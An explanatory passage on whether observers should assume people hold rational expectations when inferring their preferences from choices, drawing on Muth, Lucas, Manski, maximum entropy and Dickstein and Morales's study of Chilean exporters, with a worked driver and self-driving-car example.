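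Anyone who understood this pattern could profit from it by running a farm, speculating or selling forecasts to farmers. Muth argued that such opportunities disappear only when firms' average expectation matches the theory's prediction. He allowed for firms disagreeing and making mistakes, because individual errors largely cancel out in the average if they aren't strongly correlated. He cited a 1954 study by Heady and Kaldor in which average expectations of farm prices were considerably more accurate than simple extrapolation, though individual expectations varied widely.

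Knowing farmers' average expectation may be enough to predict the price of pigs if that average is accurate, but estimating how much one farmer dislikes risk requires knowing that farmer's own expectation. In *Rational Expectations and Learning from Experience*, DeCanio (1979) argues that whether competition drives out firms with wrong expectations depends on how costly and difficult it is to form correct ones.

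Competition also does little to correct mistakes that don't lower a person's payoff. Suppose that, at the true odds, the safe road and the icy shortcut both give the driver from earlier an average payoff of 9. He then has little reason to find out that his chance of getting through on the shortcut is 0.9 rather than 0.6. An observer who assumes he knows the odds will still infer a reward of −3 for ice.

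Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), gave another reason to assume rational expectations. He argued that people change their decision rules when policy changes, and an economist who assumes rational expectations can work out what people will believe under the new policy. Lucas thought people would usually adapt slowly, so the prediction suits the long run better than the first year.

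The other reason is discipline. In Milton Friedman's theory of consumption, people spend a fixed share *k* of their permanent income, the part they expect to last. Across households, an extra dollar of current income then goes with extra spending of

$$k\,\frac{\text{variance of permanent income}}{\text{variance of permanent income}+\text{variance of temporary income}}$$

Suppose *k* is 0.9, and permanent differences make up 80 per cent of the variance in civil servants' incomes but half of the variance in farmers'. If people know this, the extra spending for each extra dollar of income should be 72 cents among civil servants and 45 cents among farmers. An economist can calculate both figures from income records and check them against spending. If the variances are just people's beliefs, the theory fits any two figures from 0 to 90 cents, and Lucas concluded that it then "lacks content".

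Lucas's argument is a good reason to restrict the beliefs economists can attribute to people, but it doesn't show that those beliefs should match the true probabilities. Using people's stated beliefs would also stop economists from inventing a new mistaken belief to explain every surprising choice.

### How well do people learn the odds?

Manski extends his argument about students to everyone who tries to learn the odds, because they face the same problems as economists. Economists seldom learn the true probabilities completely, so he considers it "hopelessly optimistic" to suppose that everyone else generally does.

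People don't see the results of options they turn down, and the driver example shows how much this matters. If he starts out giving himself a 0.6 chance of getting through, he will take the icy shortcut about 24 times in 200 trips and get through on 21 or 22 of them, which should change his mind. If he starts at 0.3, he will take it about once in 150 trips and may never learn he was wrong. People therefore correct optimism about an option faster than pessimism, because pessimists avoid the option.

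Theorists have studied whether people who keep revising their forecasts end up with rational expectations. Some learning rules produce them under particular conditions, but Eusepi and Preston (2023) report that this research did not decisively show that rational expectations are the natural outcome.

Evidence about experienced choosers is mixed. Racetrack odds closely match horses' relative chances between about 4/1 and 9/1, where bettors see plenty of winners, but not for long shots, which rarely win. Few employees who had used a newer health plan for a year expected it to involve a lot of paperwork, though people who feared paperwork may have avoided that plan. Professional tennis players have years of practice, immediate feedback and a lot at stake, yet Anderson and colleagues found that most elite servers could win more often by aiming differently.

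### The cost of estimating beliefs

An observer who estimates beliefs from choices avoids the bias that comes from assuming the wrong beliefs, but the resulting preference estimates vary more from sample to sample. An estimate's average squared error is its squared bias plus its variance, so removing the bias doesn't always make the estimate more accurate.

If the observer sees 100 of the driver's trips when getting through is worth 10 and 100 when it is worth 12, with softmax choice and σ equal to 1, the standard error of the estimated reward for ice is about 0.2 if the observer assumes a value for the driver's belief and about 2.1 if the observer estimates the belief too. The standard error of the estimated belief is about 19 percentage points. In this model, estimating the belief gives a more accurate reward only if the assumed belief is wrong by more than that standard error. Estimating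 is therefore more accurate for this driver, whose belief is 30 points from the true odds, but not for someone whose belief is 10 points off. With 1,000 trips at each prize, the threshold falls to about 6 points.

An observer whose model allows for false beliefs can also mistake a real preference for an error. Suppose the driver's neighbour knows that the chance of getting through is 0.9 and dislikes ice by 3 units. He also takes the shortcut on 12 per cent of trips. An observer who allows for false beliefs but not for feelings about ice will infer that he puts the chance at 0.6. A self-driving car that "corrects" this belief will assign the shortcut a value of 9 and take it, although the shortcut is worth only 6 to him and the safe road is worth 8. A prior that favours accurate beliefs makes this mistake less likely, but brings back some of the bias when beliefs are wrong.

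### The case for equal probabilities

The case for uniform beliefs doesn't depend on learning. According to the principle of insufficient reason, someone with no reason to think one possibility likelier than another should give them equal probabilities. The physicist Edwin Jaynes generalised this in 1957 as the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the probabilities that maximise

$$H=-\sum_x q(x)\log q(x)$$

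subject to whatever the person knows. If she knows only that a parcel will take one, two or three days, each gets a probability of 1/3. If she also knows that the average is 2.5 days, the probabilities are 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616.

Both principles describe what someone with limited information should believe. They suit an experiment with identical boxes and no clues, provided the subjects list the possibilities as the experimenter does. They are a poor guide to a person's beliefs when only the observer lacks information. An observer who doesn't know when a woman expects her parcel should consider many beliefs she might hold, and has no reason to conclude that she thinks every delivery day is equally likely.

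### Ranges of belief and small departures

Manski has proposed that an observer who can't defend a single belief should specify a set of plausible ones and report every preference that fits the choices under at least one of them. Suppose the observer thinks the driver's belief about getting through is between 0.5 and 0.95. The shortcut is worth 6 to the driver in total, so the reward for ice must be between −3.5 and +1. If the driver learns that the true chance is 0.9, he could take the shortcut on 8 to 88 per cent of trips. If a toll instead lowers the safe road's value to 6, the observer can still make a single prediction, 50 per cent.

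The set has to contain the person's real belief. If the observer allows only beliefs from 0.7 to 0.95, the reward comes out between −3.5 and −1, and the observer wrongly concludes that the driver must dislike ice.

An observer who allows for a wide set of beliefs may also learn very little about preferences. Suppose 73 per cent of commuters take the train instead of driving, and only travel time matters to them. The train is then worth 1 unit more to them than the car. If they all expect the train to save the same amount of time, between 5 and 10 minutes, a minute is worth between 0.1 and 0.2 units. But if they might expect anything from losing 5 minutes to saving 10, a minute could be worth 0.1 units or any larger amount, because a tiny expected saving would explain their choice if time were valuable enough. Manski proved that in choices between two options, the range of possible preferences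 is generally unlimited if the observer can almost never tell which option people expect to do better.

When stated beliefs are available, an observer can instead start from rational expectations and depart from them only as far as needed to fit the data. In a 2018 version of their paper, D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues calculate the smallest change to people's stated beliefs that would make them compatible with rational expectations. Suppose half of all workers expect to earn $40,000 and half expect $60,000, but half actually earn $45,000 and half $55,000. Moving each belief $5,000 towards $50,000 is enough. The size of the change is also how large the errors in people's answers would have to be for their real expectations to be rational.

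Researchers use surveys of people's beliefs to check how far a model's results depend on assuming rational expectations. The survey and the model's data can cover different people. In a standard model of saving, people's spending responded less to permanent changes in income once researchers relaxed that assumption.

The smallest departure can be much smaller than the real one. In the earlier example, where workers in each group expected the other group's earnings, the method finds no departure.

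### What Chilean exporters knew

Even an observer who is sure that people have rational expectations can't tell what they expect without knowing what information they have. Dickstein and Morales studied this problem in *What Do Exporters Know?* (2018), using Chilean firms' decisions to export between 1995 and 2005 to estimate the fixed cost of selling in a foreign country. In their model, a firm exports to a country if a fifth of its expected revenue there is more than this cost.

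They tried three assumptions about what firms knew. The first was that firms had perfect foresight, except about shocks particular to one firm in one country. The second was that firms knew only the distance to the country, Chile's exports there in the previous year, and their own domestic sales in the previous year. The third was that firms knew at least those three things and possibly more. The table shows the average fixed costs they estimated for chemical firms, with 95 per cent confidence ranges in the last row.

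| What firms knew | Argentina | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except firm-specific shocks | $868,000 | $2,621,000 | $1,645,000 |
| Only the three facts | $349,000 | $1,069,000 | $668,000 |
| At least the three facts | $80,000–$103,000 | $309,000–$414,000 | $181,000–$240,000 |

Assuming that firms have perfect foresight makes entry costs look too high. A firm may stay out of Japan because it doesn't foresee that it would do well there. An economist who assumes the firm did foresee this has to conclude that entering Japan is very expensive.

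The third row relies on moment inequalities, which are limits that hold on average whatever else the firms knew. In a softmax version of the method, let *d* be 1 if a firm exports and 0 if it doesn't, *f* the fixed cost, and *R* the profit the firm expects before paying it. Softmax choice implies that the average of (1 − *d*)*e*^(*R*−*f*) − *d* is zero. The economist sees only the actual profit. If firms' forecasting errors average zero, replacing the expected profit with the actual one can only raise this average, because the exponential function curves upwards and so rises more for a positive error than it falls for a negative error of the same size. The new average is therefore at least zero, which puts an upper limit on *f*. A matching inequality for the firms that export gives a lower limit.

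Suppose firms expect a profit of 3 before the fixed cost, and the profit turns out to be 1 or 5 with equal probability. Half of the firms export, so the true fixed cost is 3. Without knowing what firms expected, the economist can calculate that the cost is between 1.7 and 4.3. If profits turn out to be 2 or 4, the range narrows to between 2.6 and 3.4. According to a guide to the method from Washington University in St. Louis, the economist never has to specify how beliefs vary between firms, but gets a range instead of a single estimate. The method still assumes rational expectations, so it would fail if exporters were systematically too optimistic.

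Dickstein and Morales also used the inequalities to test what firms knew. If firms use a fact in their forecasts, that fact can't predict their errors, so the inequalities should hold within each group when firms are grouped by that fact. The tests rejected perfect foresight, but not the assumption that all firms knew the three basic facts. They also didn't reject the assumption that large firms knew the previous year's market conditions in each country, even for large firms that hadn't exported the year before. They usually rejected that assumption for small firms, including those that had exported.

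Firms therefore don't seem to have learned about foreign markets by exporting. How much they could gain from the information may matter more. In a simulation, learning the previous year's market conditions would raise large chemical firms' average export profits by 22 to 25 per cent, but those of small firms, which lacked this information, by at most 0.1 per cent. This is what Muth's argument about profit would suggest.

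The assumption also affects predictions about policy. In an earlier version of *What do Exporters Know?*, Dickstein and Morales (2015) found that lower fixed costs would increase the number of exporters by about 30 per cent less than existing methods predicted.

### Choosing an assumption

Assuming true probabilities is most reasonable when people make the same choice often, soon see the result, and lose a lot by being wrong. It also helps if they see the results of the options they turn down. Harold Zurcher, the bus superintendent, could learn how far buses travel in a month whatever he decided about their engines. He had less chance to learn how often engines fail at mileages he never let them reach, so Rust's estimate of running costs could partly reflect a false belief about those failures.

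Correct beliefs are hard to justify assuming when people choose a college, because they usually do it once, wait decades for the full result, and never see how the alternative would have turned out. For such choices, people's stated beliefs are a better starting point. If no one has collected them, a range of plausible beliefs is the next best option. High stakes don't make up for a lack of feedback. A house fire can ruin a family, but most families never have one, so they don't learn the odds from experience.

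With a short record of choices, estimating beliefs freely may add more error than it removes. Estimating them freely is more attractive with a longer record, but only if something in the record, such as a change in payoffs, makes it possible to distinguish beliefs from preferences.

For predictions in the same setting, the choice of assumption may not matter. In a new setting, the observer can check whether the plausible beliefs lead to different decisions. If the passenger's reward for ice is between −3.5 and +1, a self-driving car that knows the true odds will value the shortcut at between 5.5 and 10. If roadworks reduce the safe road's value to 2, the car should take the shortcut whichever belief is right. If the safe road is still worth 8, the car should ask the passenger how he feels about ice.
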